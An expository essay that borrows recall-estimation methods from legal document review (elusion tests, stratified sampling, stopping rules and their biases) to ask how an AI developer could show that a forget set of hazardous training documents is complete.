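# Recall estimation in legal document review as a model for showing that a hazardous-content forget set is complete

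## What is being measured, and what would it mean for a forget set to be complete?

Recall is the share of a collection's relevant documents that a search has found. Lawyers estimate it when they hand over documents in litigation, and medical researchers worry about it when they try to gather every trial of a treatment for a systematic review. Neither group knows at the outset how many relevant documents exist, so they have to estimate from a sample how many they have missed.

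AI developers face a similar problem. Some of the documents used to train a language model may contain information that the developer does not want it to learn, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The developer can remove these documents before training or try to remove their effect afterwards. Either way, someone usually compiles a list of such documents, which machine-learning researchers call the forget set.

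A lawyer may tell a court that, with 95% confidence, a review found at least 80% of the relevant documents. The confidence level means that, over many repeated samples, the lawyer's procedure would give a true statement at least 95% of the time. A developer may want to tell a regulator that a forget set contains every document that teaches the hazard. Unlike the lawyer's claim, this one includes no percentage and no allowance for error. Whether a developer could make a claim like the lawyer's, and whether it would be worth having, depends first on what each of them is counting.

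### Document review in litigation

Discovery is the stage of a civil lawsuit in which one party must give the other its documents that bear on the dispute. The requesting party describes what it wants without having seen the files, and the producing party then searches them on its opponent's behalf. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) explains that under the US federal rules the duty covers every document relevant to the request, not only the important ones, so the producing party aims for high recall. A court can sanction a party for failing to return relevant documents, and also for returning too many irrelevant ones. The law requires a reasonable search rather than a perfect one, at a cost in proportion to the dispute.

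Reviewers can rarely read every document. In the Legal Track of TREC, an annual evaluation of search methods run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reviewers averaged 20 to 25 documents an hour. At 20 an hour, a million documents would take 50,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 25 people. Oard and Webber cite one review of 1.6 million documents by 225 attorneys.

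For a long time the usual remedy was keyword search, in which lawyers read only the documents that contained certain terms. It worked much less well than its users thought. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2020) describe an experiment, published by David Blair and M. E. Maron in 1985, in which lawyers and paralegals searched for documents on 51 topics connected with a train accident. They refined their searches until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, which may have helped to mislead them because they couldn't see the relevant documents they had missed.

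Technology-assisted review (TAR) replaces the keyword list with a classifier, a program that learns from human judgements to score documents by their likely relevance. (AI papers also use "TAR" for an unrelated tamper-resistance method.) *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) distinguishes two ways of organising the work.

In a two-phase review, people first label a set of training documents. The software usually picks these by active learning, selecting the documents whose labels should improve the classifier most, such as those that score near the line between relevant and irrelevant. When training ends, the classifier scores the whole collection, and the team excludes every document below a chosen cutoff. In the second phase, reviewers read the remaining documents, though they sometimes skip this step. *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review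 Workflows* (2021) describes a US Department of Justice order under which no human checks relevance in the second phase.

In a one-phase review, reviewers train the classifier as they read. Grossman and Cormack call their version continuous active learning. The team starts with one or more relevant documents, the classifier ranks the rest, and reviewers read a batch from the top. The team adds their relevance decisions to the training data, and the classifier ranks the remaining documents again. This repeats until the top of the ranking holds very few relevant documents, none of them new or important. Reviewers have read every document that counts as found.

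The choice between a one-phase and a two-phase review depends a good deal on what the reviewers cost. Each label on a training document affects how the classifier treats many others, so some firms want expensive senior attorneys for the training phase and cheaper staff for the bulk of the review, which favours two phases. Lewis and colleagues prefer one phase when every reader costs the same. A developer's filter for hazardous text is closest to a two-phase review with no human reader in the second phase. A classifier scores the corpus, and the developer removes the documents above the cutoff without anyone reading them.

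### Four cells

Take a collection of 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are relevant. A team reviews 100,000 of them and finds 8,000 relevant ones.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 8,000 | 92,000 | 100,000 |
| Not reviewed (the null set) | 2,000 | 898,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

All the basic measures come from this table:

- Prevalence, the relevant share of the whole collection, is 10,000/1,000,000, or 1%.
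- Recall is 8,000/10,000, or 80%.
- Precision, the relevant share of what the team selected, is 8,000/100,000, or 8%.
- Elusion, the relevant share of the null set, is 2,000/900,000, or about 0.22%.

The team can count the top row because it has read those documents. The row below requires an estimate from a sample of the null set, which introduces error.

Elusion is popular because a plain random sample of the unread documents is enough to estimate it, but it is easy to misread. The team's elusion of 0.22% sounds as though it missed almost nothing, when it missed a fifth of the relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack give the extreme case of a "vacuous review" that labels every document irrelevant. In a collection with 1% prevalence, this review has an elusion of 1% and labels 99% of the documents correctly, but finds none of the relevant ones.

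What elusion lacks is the number of documents found. Recall is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{found}}{\text{found} + \text{elusion} \times \text{size of null set}}$$

An elusion of 0.22% in a null set of 900,000 means about 2,000 missed documents. Recall is then 80% if the team found 8,000 relevant documents, but only 20% if it found 500.

This problem is worse when the material is rare, as hazardous text presumably is. Suppose that one in 10,000 documents in a corpus of a billion is a target document, meaning that it meets the chosen definition of hazardous content, whether or not anyone has found it. A filter that removes nothing then has an elusion of 0.01% and leaves all 100,000 target documents in the corpus. Without filtering anything, a developer could truthfully announce that 99.99% of the training corpus was clean.

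Recall can also mislead when it is unclear which stage of the review it describes. The 80% in the table assumes that reviewers recognise every relevant document they open. If they recognised 85% of them, the party would hand over 6,800 documents, and end-to-end recall would be 68%. The recall rates of successive stages multiply. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if a keyword filter, a classifier and a human reviewer each catch 70% of the relevant documents that reach them, together they find 34% of all the relevant documents.

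A recall figure can also mislead because of the collection it covers. Lawyers usually shrink the collection before review by excluding certain people's files, date ranges or file types, and Oard and Webber point out that they then compute recall only on what remains. A relevant email on an excluded backup tape counts neither as found nor as missed. Similarly, if a developer sampled only the English web pages in a corpus, the recall figure would not cover the scanned textbooks or the code.

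### What a developer does with the list

Pretraining data filtering removes the selected documents before a model is trained. In exact retraining, the developer discards a finished model and trains a new one from scratch on the corpus without the forget set. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) describes retraining as a guarantee of complete removal that often takes too much computation to carry out. Approximate unlearning takes less computation because the developer instead adjusts the existing model to resemble the one retraining would produce.

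Filtering and retraining require identifying every target document, because any document missing from the list is trained on like any other. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) study image classifiers with corrupted training data. They call the fraction of corrupted data known when unlearning begins the "discovery rate", which is equivalent to recall. They observe that when this rate is below 100%, retraining without the known examples doesn't solve the problem, because the others are still in the training set.

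The effect of examples missing from the forget set depends on how alike they are. If the corrupted images share a pattern, such as a small mark an attacker added to force a wrong label, a few of them are enough for the model to relearn the pattern. If the corruption consists of random labelling mistakes, the damage is limited to the mislabelled images. Hazardous text might behave in either way, and experiments on small image datasets cannot show which.

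With approximate unlearning, the purpose of the list is less clear. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers have used "unlearning" for two different aims. "Untraining" removes the influence of the particular documents in the forget set. "Unlearning", in their stricter use, removes the whole concept or behaviour that those documents represent. In their notation, $D$ is the training data, $S$ is the forget set, $S^{\text{full}}$ is all the examples of the behaviour in $D$, and $A(\cdot)$ is the model that a training algorithm produces from a dataset. Untraining aims at the model $A(D \setminus S)$ and unlearning aims at $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, although both receive only $S$ as the forget set.

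In document review terms, $S^{\text{full}}$ is the set of target documents, recall is the share of them in $S$, and the rest are the undiscovered forget data. If recall is 100%, untraining and unlearning have the same aim. Below that, an untraining method leaves the influence of the missing documents in place, and an unlearning method has to generalise to them from the documents it was given.

Published work on removing hazardous knowledge mostly relies on this kind of generalisation. Triantafillou and colleagues add that researchers who work on large pretrained models often do not control the training data, so their forget sets may contain texts that were never in it. Such a forget set could have a recall of zero, and the method might still work.

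Some evidence suggests that the examples can be quite rough. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) notes that WMDP, a widely used benchmark of hazardous knowledge, supplies only fragments of each article for unlearning. In its experiments, hiding up to about 30% of the forget text made little difference to the result. But leaving documents off the list is a more serious defect than hiding words inside listed ones, so this result may not carry over. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports that when the aim was to erase memorised data, an incomplete request left memorised data behind. Padding the request with text the model had never seen erased nothing more and badly damaged the model's general ability. Adding lookalike documents from elsewhere is therefore not a safe way to make up for an incomplete list, at least when the aim is to erase memorised data.

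### What certified unlearning certifies

Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee, and the word "certified" might suggest that somebody has checked the list. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) took its standard from differential privacy, a framework that limits how far any single record can change the output of a computation. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues set out, an unlearning algorithm $U$ meets the standard if, for any dataset $D$, any forget set $S$ within it and any set $R$ of possible models,

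$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both small, nobody can reliably tell the unlearned model from one that never trained on $S$.

This definition takes the forget set $S$ as given. The comparison model, $A(D \setminus S)$, has trained on every target document missing from $S$. An algorithm can therefore meet the definition perfectly and still produce a model that learned hazardous content from those documents.

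An empty forget set, the counterpart of the vacuous review, shows this. If $S$ is empty, then $D \setminus S = D$, and an algorithm that returns the original model unchanged satisfies both inequalities with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$.

A less artificial case is a model whose developer used differential privacy in training. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) includes a proposition that such a model already counts as certified, with no further work. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the guarantee holds at full strength for one record and weakens as the forget set grows. They also point out that such a model can contain excellent general knowledge of a subject and still need no change to "forget" any one document about it.

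Even with a perfect list, an unlearning algorithm cannot always provide the guarantee for the documents on it. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) considers algorithms that see only the trained model and the forget set. Its simplest example is a classifier that stores only the position of the leftmost positive example. If that example is deleted, the correct answer becomes the position of the second-leftmost, which the classifier never stored. Two datasets can therefore produce the same model but require different models after the same deletion, and no algorithm with only those inputs can match both.

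### Three meanings of "complete"

A developer who calls the removal of a hazard complete could mean that the forget set lists every target document, that the model has fully forgotten every listed document, or that the model can no longer do the dangerous thing. Researchers measure each of these differently, and a good score on one is weak evidence for the others.

*Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "completeness" to mean how fully a model has forgotten the listed examples. It scores each training example from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model responds to that example purely by generalising from other data. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) instead tests whether the model still has the capability, and reports near-chance accuracy on WMDP. Neither figure indicates how many target documents the forget set missed.

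A complete list, successful forgetting of the listed documents, and loss of the capability do not always occur together. Triantafillou and colleagues describe an auditor who runs a membership inference attack, which tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. The attack may fail on every listed document, as it would if they had been forgotten, but succeed on other documents on the same subject. Even if the list is complete, the model may keep the capability, because a model that never trained on the listed documents can still answer questions about them by generalising from the rest of its training data. The capability could also disappear despite gaps in the list, if the missing documents are too few to teach it or the unlearning method generalises well.

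Recall estimation measures only how complete the list is. Experiments on models are needed to find out how a given gap in the list affects the capability, because that depends on how models learn. The list's completeness and the capability are most closely linked in filtering and retraining, where every missed document stays in the training data, and least closely in methods that use the forget set as a handful of examples.

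Even the claim about the list assumes that "all the target documents" is a definite set. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to concepts for which this is true. They set aside general capabilities such as edge detection in images, which may arise from many different examples with no natural boundary. Knowledge of one particular recipe probably has such a boundary, but general laboratory competence probably does not. Lawyers avoid the worst of this problem because a written request for production specifies what to look for, and recall is measured only relative to that request. A developer would have to write an equivalent rule, one that a reader could apply to one document at a time, before anyone could estimate what share of the target documents the forget set contains.

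## How do reviewers estimate the share of relevant documents they have found?

Once a team has a written definition of relevance, it can estimate recall by drawing documents at random and having someone read them. The methods differ mainly in where the sample comes from. The collection described earlier can illustrate all of them. It has 1,000,000 documents, 10,000 of them relevant, and a team found 8,000 of the relevant ones by reading 100,000 documents. True recall is 80%, but the team doesn't know this. For now, this example assumes that nobody misjudges a document.

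### Sampling the whole collection

In the direct method, the team draws a random sample from the entire collection, and someone reads all of it. If the review had found $tp$ of the relevant documents in the sample and missed $fn$ of them, then

$$\text{estimated recall} = \frac{tp}{tp + fn}$$

In a two-phase review, the team often has experts label such a sample separately and does not use those labels to train the classifier. Practitioners call the sample a control set.

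The direct method is simple, and the team doesn't need to scale anything up, but only the relevant documents in the sample contribute to the estimate. A sample of 1,500 from this collection would contain about 15 relevant documents. If the review had found 12 of those 15, the estimate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 96%.

Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that estimating recall to within five percentage points takes a sample containing about 385 relevant documents, though many practitioners believe that 385 documents of any kind are enough. In their worked example, a quarter of the collection is relevant, so a sample of 1,600 documents yields 400 relevant ones and a recall estimate of 87.5%, give or take 3.3 points. If only 1% of the collection were relevant, a team would have to read about 40,000 documents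 to find 400 relevant ones. Grossman and Cormack, in *Comments on "The Implications of Rule 26(g)"* (2014), judged this direct method statistically sound but "quite burdensome" when relevant documents are rare.

### Sampling the null set

The team already knows that it found 8,000 relevant documents, so it only needs to estimate how many it missed. In the elusion method, it does this by sampling only the null set. If $r$ of the $n$ sampled documents are relevant, estimated elusion is $r/n$, which the team puts into the earlier formula for recall.

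Suppose the team draws 1,500 documents from the 900,000 in the null set and 3 are relevant. The estimated elusion is 0.2%, which implies 1,800 missed documents. If the review found 8,000 relevant documents, its estimated recall is 8,000/9,800, or about 82%.

This estimate is close to the truth, but a slightly different sample would have changed it a lot, because each relevant document in the sample represents 600 in the null set. Two relevant documents would have given an estimate of 87%, and five would have given 73%. If a reviewer changed their mind about one borderline document, the estimate would move by about five points.

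A confidence interval shows how much the luck of the draw matters. The standard choice for a proportion is the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. Oard and Webber define its lower end $p_l$ and upper end $p_u$ as the solutions of

$$\sum_{k=r}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_l^k(1-p_l)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{r}\binom{n}{k}p_u^k(1-p_u)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

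where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The upper end is the elusion rate at which a sample of 1,500 would contain three or fewer relevant documents only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate at which it would contain three or more only 2.5% of the time.

For 3 in 1,500, the range runs from about 0.04% to 0.58%. That is roughly 370 to 5,250 missed documents, so recall could be anywhere from about 60% to 96%. The lawyer Ralph Losey argues on his blog that a team can only know its recall as a range like this one (e-Discovery Team, *In Legal Search Exact Recall Can Never Be Known*, 2014).

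"Exact" here means that the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, however small the sample. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, notes that exact intervals often contain it more than 95% of the time, which makes them wider than necessary. The simplest alternative, based on the normal distribution, works badly when elusion is low. For 3 in 1,500 it gives −0.03% to 0.43%, although elusion can't be negative. Using the upper end, the team would claim a recall of at least 68% instead of 60%.

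Court-approved search protocols often mention a sample of 2,399 documents. Oard and Webber explain that this size keeps the exact 95% confidence interval within two percentage points of the estimate, whatever the proportion. That margin is far too wide for elusion. In a null set of 900,000, two points is 18,000 documents, more than twice as many as the review found. The interval is narrower when elusion is close to zero, but "95% ± 2%" guarantees very little about recall.

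### When the sample contains nothing relevant

If none of the sampled documents is relevant, the elusion method gives a recall of 100%. Nobody should take this at face value, because a small sample can easily miss rare documents. When the true elusion is $p$, the chance of drawing $n$ documents with no relevant one among them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

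Under the rule of three, a team that draws $n$ documents and finds none relevant can be 95% confident that elusion is at most about $3/n$. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of drawing 300 documents, which gives a limit of 1%.

That limit is much too high for this collection, because an elusion of 1% would mean 9,000 missed documents and a recall of 47%. A sample of 1,500 with no relevant documents lowers the limit to 0.2%, which supports a recall of at least 82%. To support at least 95%, the team would have to sample about 6,400 documents without finding a relevant one.

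### Reporting the range

Losey proposed making the interval the official result. His method, which he describes in e-Discovery Team's *Introducing "ei-Recall"*, uses one random sample of the null set at the end of a project. The team calculates the exact interval on elusion and converts its ends into a low and a high count of missed documents, $FN_l$ and $FN_h$. If $TP$ is the number of relevant documents found, the two ends of the recall range are

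$$R_l = \frac{TP}{TP + FN_h}, \qquad R_h = \frac{TP}{TP + FN_l}$$

This calculation gives the range of 60% to 96%. Losey recommends a sample of at least 1,500 documents in any case of significant size. He proposed the method to replace eRecall, an earlier method that gives only a single figure from the elusion sample.

The recall range is as reliable as the elusion interval as long as $TP$ is a true count. Losey therefore limits the method to projects in which people have checked the documents marked relevant a second time, so that nearly all of them are relevant. A developer whose filter removes documents that no one has read doesn't have a true count and would need a second sample, drawn from the removed documents, to estimate how many were hazardous.

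Estimating both numbers makes the statistics harder. Oard and Webber warn that a ratio of two estimates is biased, sometimes substantially, and in 2013 they knew of no exact confidence interval for recall from two separate samples. Webber had compared nine approximate intervals. To compute the best of them, reviewers start with a broad assumption about the proportion of relevant documents in each group, update it with the sample results, and simulate many plausible values of recall.

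Losey defines the null set as every document that the party will not hand over, including those that reviewers read and rejected. In the example, the team would sample from 992,000 documents instead of 900,000. It could then find relevant documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected, which an ordinary elusion test cannot do. But in his e-Discovery Team post, he allows a team to leave out the rejected documents if it trusts the reviewers' decisions.

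### Dividing by a prevalence estimate

Many teams sample the whole collection at the start to get an idea of how much relevant material it contains. They can later divide the number of documents found by this estimate:

$$\text{estimated recall} = \frac{F}{N \times \text{estimated prevalence}}$$

where $F$ is the number of relevant documents found and $N$ is the size of the collection. If 15 documents in a sample of 1,500 are relevant, estimated prevalence is 1%, and the method gives the correct recall of 80%. If only 10 are relevant, the estimated total is 6,667 and recall is 120%. For this collection, nearly one sample in five would give a figure above 100%. Even with the ideal result of 15, the 95% interval runs from 49% to 143%.

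The team's understanding of relevance also usually changes during a review, so its labels on the first sample may be out of date by the end. Losey used to calculate recall this way but gave it up as too unreliable, except in small cases. He also tried combining the early sample with the final elusion sample, but found that reading a larger elusion sample was a better use of the effort.

Ahmadia and colleagues use a prevalence estimate differently, by subtracting the estimated number of missed documents from the estimated total. In their example, an early sample gives an estimate of 10,000 relevant documents in a collection of 500,000. A sample of 1,500 from the null set contains 10 relevant documents, which implies about 3,290 missed documents and a recall of 67%. They give a 95% interval of 41% to 83%, but calculate it as if the total of 10,000 were certain. That total is also an estimate,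 so the real uncertainty is wider. If the early sample had given a total of 5,000, the lower end of the interval would have been negative.

### The cost of rarity

The number of documents a team must read depends mostly on prevalence. The table gives rough sample sizes for estimating a recall of 80% to within five percentage points when the team has reviewed a tenth of a large collection. They come from the normal approximation, which is adequate here because the samples contain enough relevant documents.

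| Prevalence | Direct method | Elusion method | Division by prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,500 | 1,700 | 8,900 |
| 1% | 25,000 | 18,000 | 97,000 |
| 0.1% | 250,000 | 180,000 | 980,000 |
| 0.01% | 2.5 million | 1.8 million | 9.8 million |

Dividing by prevalence requires reading about four times as many documents as the direct method because it ignores which sampled documents the review had found. The elusion method requires a little over a quarter fewer documents than the direct method, but a tenfold fall in prevalence still multiplies the number by about ten. At a prevalence of one in 10,000 and a reading speed of 20 documents an hour, even the elusion method would take 90,000 hours.

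A team can accept a less precise answer by using an elusion test instead of a control set. Lilith Bat-Leah argues for this in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, an article for ACEDS, a professional association of e-discovery specialists. She argues that elusion tests are more intuitive and may require reading fewer irrelevant documents. They also let the team train the classifier on nearly everything it has reviewed, because it doesn't have to hold back a control set.

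Bat-Leah warns against using the same sample size for every review. She imagines two reviews, each with a null set of 100,000 documents, from which a sample of 383 contains five relevant ones. Each review has therefore missed between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents. Recall is between 91% and 99% if the first review found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% if the second found only 4,000.

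She solves this by working backwards from the lowest acceptable recall. With 4,000 relevant documents found and a minimum recall of 75%, the second review can have missed at most 1,333, which is 1.33% of the null set. She calculates that a sample of 1,078 with no more than seven relevant documents would show that elusion is below this limit. If the sample contained three, recall would be between 83% and 99%.

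She compares this with a control set of around 5,000 documents, which is almost five times as large. But the control set has to estimate recall to within five percentage points, while the elusion sample only has to show that recall is above 75%. By the method used for the table, an elusion sample that estimated recall to within five points would need about 3,000 documents. Much of the saving therefore comes from the looser requirement, although that may be all the parties need.

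### Sampling every group

Reviewers mark some irrelevant documents relevant and reject some relevant ones, although everything above assumes they make no mistakes. An elusion test that samples only unread documents cannot detect either error.

Stratified validation can detect both. The team divides the collection into groups, called strata, and takes a separate random sample from each. If group $s$ contains $N_s$ documents and $r_s$ of the $n_s$ sampled are relevant, the group contains an estimated $N_s \times r_s/n_s$ relevant documents. The team then estimates recall by dividing the estimate for the documents marked relevant by the sum of the estimates for all groups.

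A well-known version comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a US case in which Grossman served as a court-appointed expert. It takes 500 of the documents that reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they rejected and 2,000 that nobody read. The samples from the running example might look like this:

| Group | Size | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
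| Marked relevant | 8,000 | 500 | 450 | 7,200 |
| Read and rejected | 92,000 | 500 | 5 | 920 |
| Unread | 900,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 1,800 |

Estimated recall is 7,200/9,920, or 73%. An elusion test on the same unread documents would have given 82%. The stratified estimate is more complete, but parts of it rest on just as few documents. Finding five relevant documents in a sample of 500 is consistent with about 300 to 2,100 relevant documents having been wrongly rejected.

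The precision of the estimate also depends on how the team divides its sample between the groups. Oard and Webber consider a collection of 500,000 documents, 5,000 of them relevant, from which a search has selected 5,000 documents, half of them relevant. If the team estimated the total number of relevant documents from a simple random sample of 2,400, 95% of estimates would fall between 3,172 and 7,190. If a tenth of the sample came from the selected documents, the range would shrink to between 3,583 and 6,622. But if half came from the selected documents, the range would be almost as wide as for the simple random sample, because the team would read too few of the unselected ones.

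Ahmadia and colleagues consider stratification unnecessary in most cases and recommend a simple random sample of the whole collection. This sample also detects reviewers' mistakes if the people who read it don't know the earlier decisions. However, this is the direct method again, and when 1% of documents are relevant, it needs a sample of about 25,000 documents for a margin of error of five percentage points.

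### The 2024 comparison

O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, tried elusion and stratified validation on the same reviews. Their documents came from an Irish lawsuit over the accounts of a failed insurance company, with claims of about US$1 billion. They used 169,000 of the more than 300 million documents, all from three people's files, and merged 55 requests for documents into ten broader ones.

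Ten barristers, working in pairs, reviewed the documents for these requests with two tools. One was Grossman and Cormack's continuous active learning (CAL), which always offers the documents most likely to be relevant. The other was a leading commercial tool, whose queue was 70% top-ranked documents, 20% documents with middling scores and 10% random documents. The barristers used CAL first for half the requests and the commercial tool first for the other half. They were to stop when fewer than 5% of the documents in three consecutive batches of 200 were relevant.

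The researchers then grouped the documents by which tool had presented them and how the barristers had judged them. For each request, they planned to sample 400 documents from each of ten such groups and 1,600 that neither tool had presented, a total of 5,600. An independent reviewer read the sampled documents without knowing the earlier decisions. The original barristers also read an elusion sample for the commercial tool, and an independent reviewer read it afterwards.

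The lawsuit settled before the work was finished, so only six requests have stratified results:

| Request | CAL, stratified | Commercial tool, stratified | Commercial tool, elusion (original barristers) | Commercial tool, elusion (independent reviewer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 87% | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 56% | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 78% | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 59% | 42% | 67% | 93% |
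| 9 | 93% | 55% | 91% | 40% |

For five of the six requests, the barristers' elusion test estimated the commercial tool's recall at 16 to 36 points higher than the stratified sample did. For request 4, its estimate was 14 points lower.

The number of documents found gives a rough check on which method was closer. For request 9, the barristers marked about 1,080 documents relevant with the commercial tool. If that was 91% of the relevant documents, there were about 1,190 in all. Yet with CAL they marked about 2,400 relevant for the same request. Unless they made many mistakes with CAL, the 91% estimate was far too high.

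The size of the gap is less certain. The study gives no confidence intervals, and its published formula doesn't show how it weighted groups of different sizes, and this weighting can change a stratified estimate considerably. Grossman and Cormack also co-authored a study in which their own tool won. This matters more for comparing the tools than for comparing the validation methods, since both methods were applied to the commercial tool.

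### What is wrong with elusion tests?

O'Halloran and colleagues want lawyers to stop using elusion tests, partly because a small sample from a collection with few relevant documents will probably contain none, which makes recall look almost perfect. This is a good argument against reporting a single figure, but the rule of three deals with the problem. A stratified sample has the same weakness, because it also has to estimate how many relevant documents remain unread.

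They also object that the original reviewers often read the elusion sample themselves, knowing that the documents are supposed to be irrelevant and that the job is nearly over. If this were the main problem, an independent reviewer should usually have found more relevant documents in the same sample, which would lower the recall estimate. This happened for only three of the ten requests. The independent reviewer's recall estimate was higher for six and unchanged for one. A team can avoid this bias by giving the sample to someone else without telling them where it came from.

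Their strongest objection is that elusion tests don't check the reviewers' decisions. Douglas Forrest, an e-discovery specialist who has advised plaintiffs in several large cases, gives an example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents relevant and reject 750,000, leaving 4 million unread. An elusion test puts recall at 76%, but samples from all three groups put it at 37%. Most of the difference comes from his very high assumption that 40% of the rejected documents were relevant. With 4% instead, recall would be 67%.

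Forrest also reports a real case from June 2026, in which the law firm Redgrave LLP studied a review for a US federal regulatory matter with few relevant documents. The elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the software reported a recall of 100%. An expert then read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions, which put recall at 64%. According to Redgrave, the elusion sample couldn't include relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected, because it was drawn only from unread documents.

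## When can a document review stop?

A recall estimate describes a review at one moment. A team that reads documents in ranked batches has to choose that moment, usually while watching the results come in. Lewis and colleagues divide the rules for choosing it into two kinds. Heuristic rules rely on patterns that most reviews follow, such as relevant documents becoming scarcer towards the end. Certification rules use a random sample to give a statistical guarantee about recall.

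### Rules of thumb

The simplest heuristic is to decide in advance how many batches to read. The team then knows what the review will cost, but the number of batches doesn't depend on how much relevant material exists. Another is to stop after a run of irrelevant documents. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (Stevenson and Bin-Hezam, 2023) mentions a project that stopped after 50 in a row. If 1% of the unread documents were relevant, 50 drawn at random would all be irrelevant about 60% of the time, so a run of that length is weak evidence that little remains.

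Many teams watch the precision of each batch instead. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, tested a version that stops the review when a batch of 200 contains 20 relevant documents or fewer. At that precision, reviewers read about ten documents for every relevant one, and a party can argue that going further would cost more than the documents are worth. But a batch's precision doesn't show how many relevant documents are left. In the Irish comparison of 2024, the barristers had a stopping rule of this kind, and the stratified estimates of their recall with continuous active learning still ranged from 56% to 93%.

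Cormack and Grossman's knee rule uses the gain curve, which plots the number of relevant documents found against the number read. The curve usually climbs steeply and then flattens. The team finds the sharpest bend, or knee, and divides the slope before it by the slope after it. Suppose the team in the running example found 7,000 relevant documents in the first 20,000 it read, and another 1,000 in the next 80,000. The rate fell from 0.35 relevant documents per document read to 0.0125, a ratio of 28. Under the rule, the team can stop once the ratio reaches 6 if it has found at least 150 relevant documents. If it has found fewer, the required ratio is 156 minus the number found, because a bend is less reliable when it is based on few documents.

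Their budget rule also requires the team to have read at least as many documents as it would expect to need to find ten relevant ones by random sampling, judging by the number found so far. In the running example this is 10 × 1,000,000/8,000, or 1,250 documents. The team may also stop once it has read 75% of the collection, whatever the shape of the curve. Cormack and Grossman designed both rules for a recall of 70%, and it is unclear how to adapt them to other targets.

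Yang and colleagues compared these rules in 450 simulated reviews of a collection of about 161,000 Reuters news articles, using 45 categories and ten different starting documents for each. With the knee and budget rules, recall typically differed from the 70% target by about 18 percentage points (root-mean-square error). Stopping at the first batch with low precision gave an error of 50 points, mostly because reviews ended far too early. Waiting for three more such batches reduced the error to 35 points.

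Better tuning might shrink these errors, but it can't turn a rule of this kind into a guarantee. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels on the selected documents alone can't put any useful limit on how much relevant material a search has missed. They compare two collections in which the selected documents and their labels are identical, but in the second, every unselected document is relevant. A team that reads only the selected documents can't tell the collections apart, so it must state the same limit for both. To be correct for the second, that limit has to allow for every unread document being relevant.

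Nobody expects a real collection to look like that, and a heuristic may work well when the ranking is good. But to avoid assuming that the ranking is good, the team must sample the unread documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also show that ruling out $m$ missed documents in a null set of $N_0$ requires labeling a number of documents proportional to $N_0/m$, however the team chooses them and even if none is relevant. By the rule of three, about $3N_0/m$ is enough for 95% confidence.

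### Testing until the result is good

A random sample doesn't solve the problem if the team keeps checking it. In one common procedure, the team labels a control set at the start, tracks the share of its relevant documents that the review has reached, and stops as soon as that share equals the recall target.

Lewis and colleagues show what goes wrong with a deliberately simple example. Every one of the $N$ documents in a collection is relevant, and the goal is a recall of 50%. The team draws a random sample of $n$ documents, where $n$ is even, and stops when the review has reached half of them. The expected recall at that point is

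$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{N+1}{N}$$

With $n = 10$ and $N = 1{,}000$, this is 45.5%. If the 1,000 documents are lined up in the order reviewers would read them, the ten sampled documents divide the line into eleven gaps of equal average length. The team stops at the fifth sampled document, after five of the eleven gaps, so on average it gets through 5/11 of the line, or about 45.5%. In about 62% of such reviews, the team would stop before reaching 50%.

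If the team had instead decided in advance to read exactly 500 documents, it would have reached 50% of the sample on average, which is correct. The error arises because the team checks repeatedly and stops at the first good result. It therefore always stops just after reaching a sampled document, when the sample makes the review look better than it is. This is called sequential bias. A larger sample reduces it, and with $n = 100$ the expected recall is 49.6%. A confidence interval calculated from the same sample at the stopping point is also biased.

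Repeated elusion tests have the same problem. Under a rule called accept on zero, a team that believes it has finished draws a sample from the null set and stops if the sample contains no relevant documents. Otherwise it adds the sample to the training data, continues the review and tests again later with a new sample.

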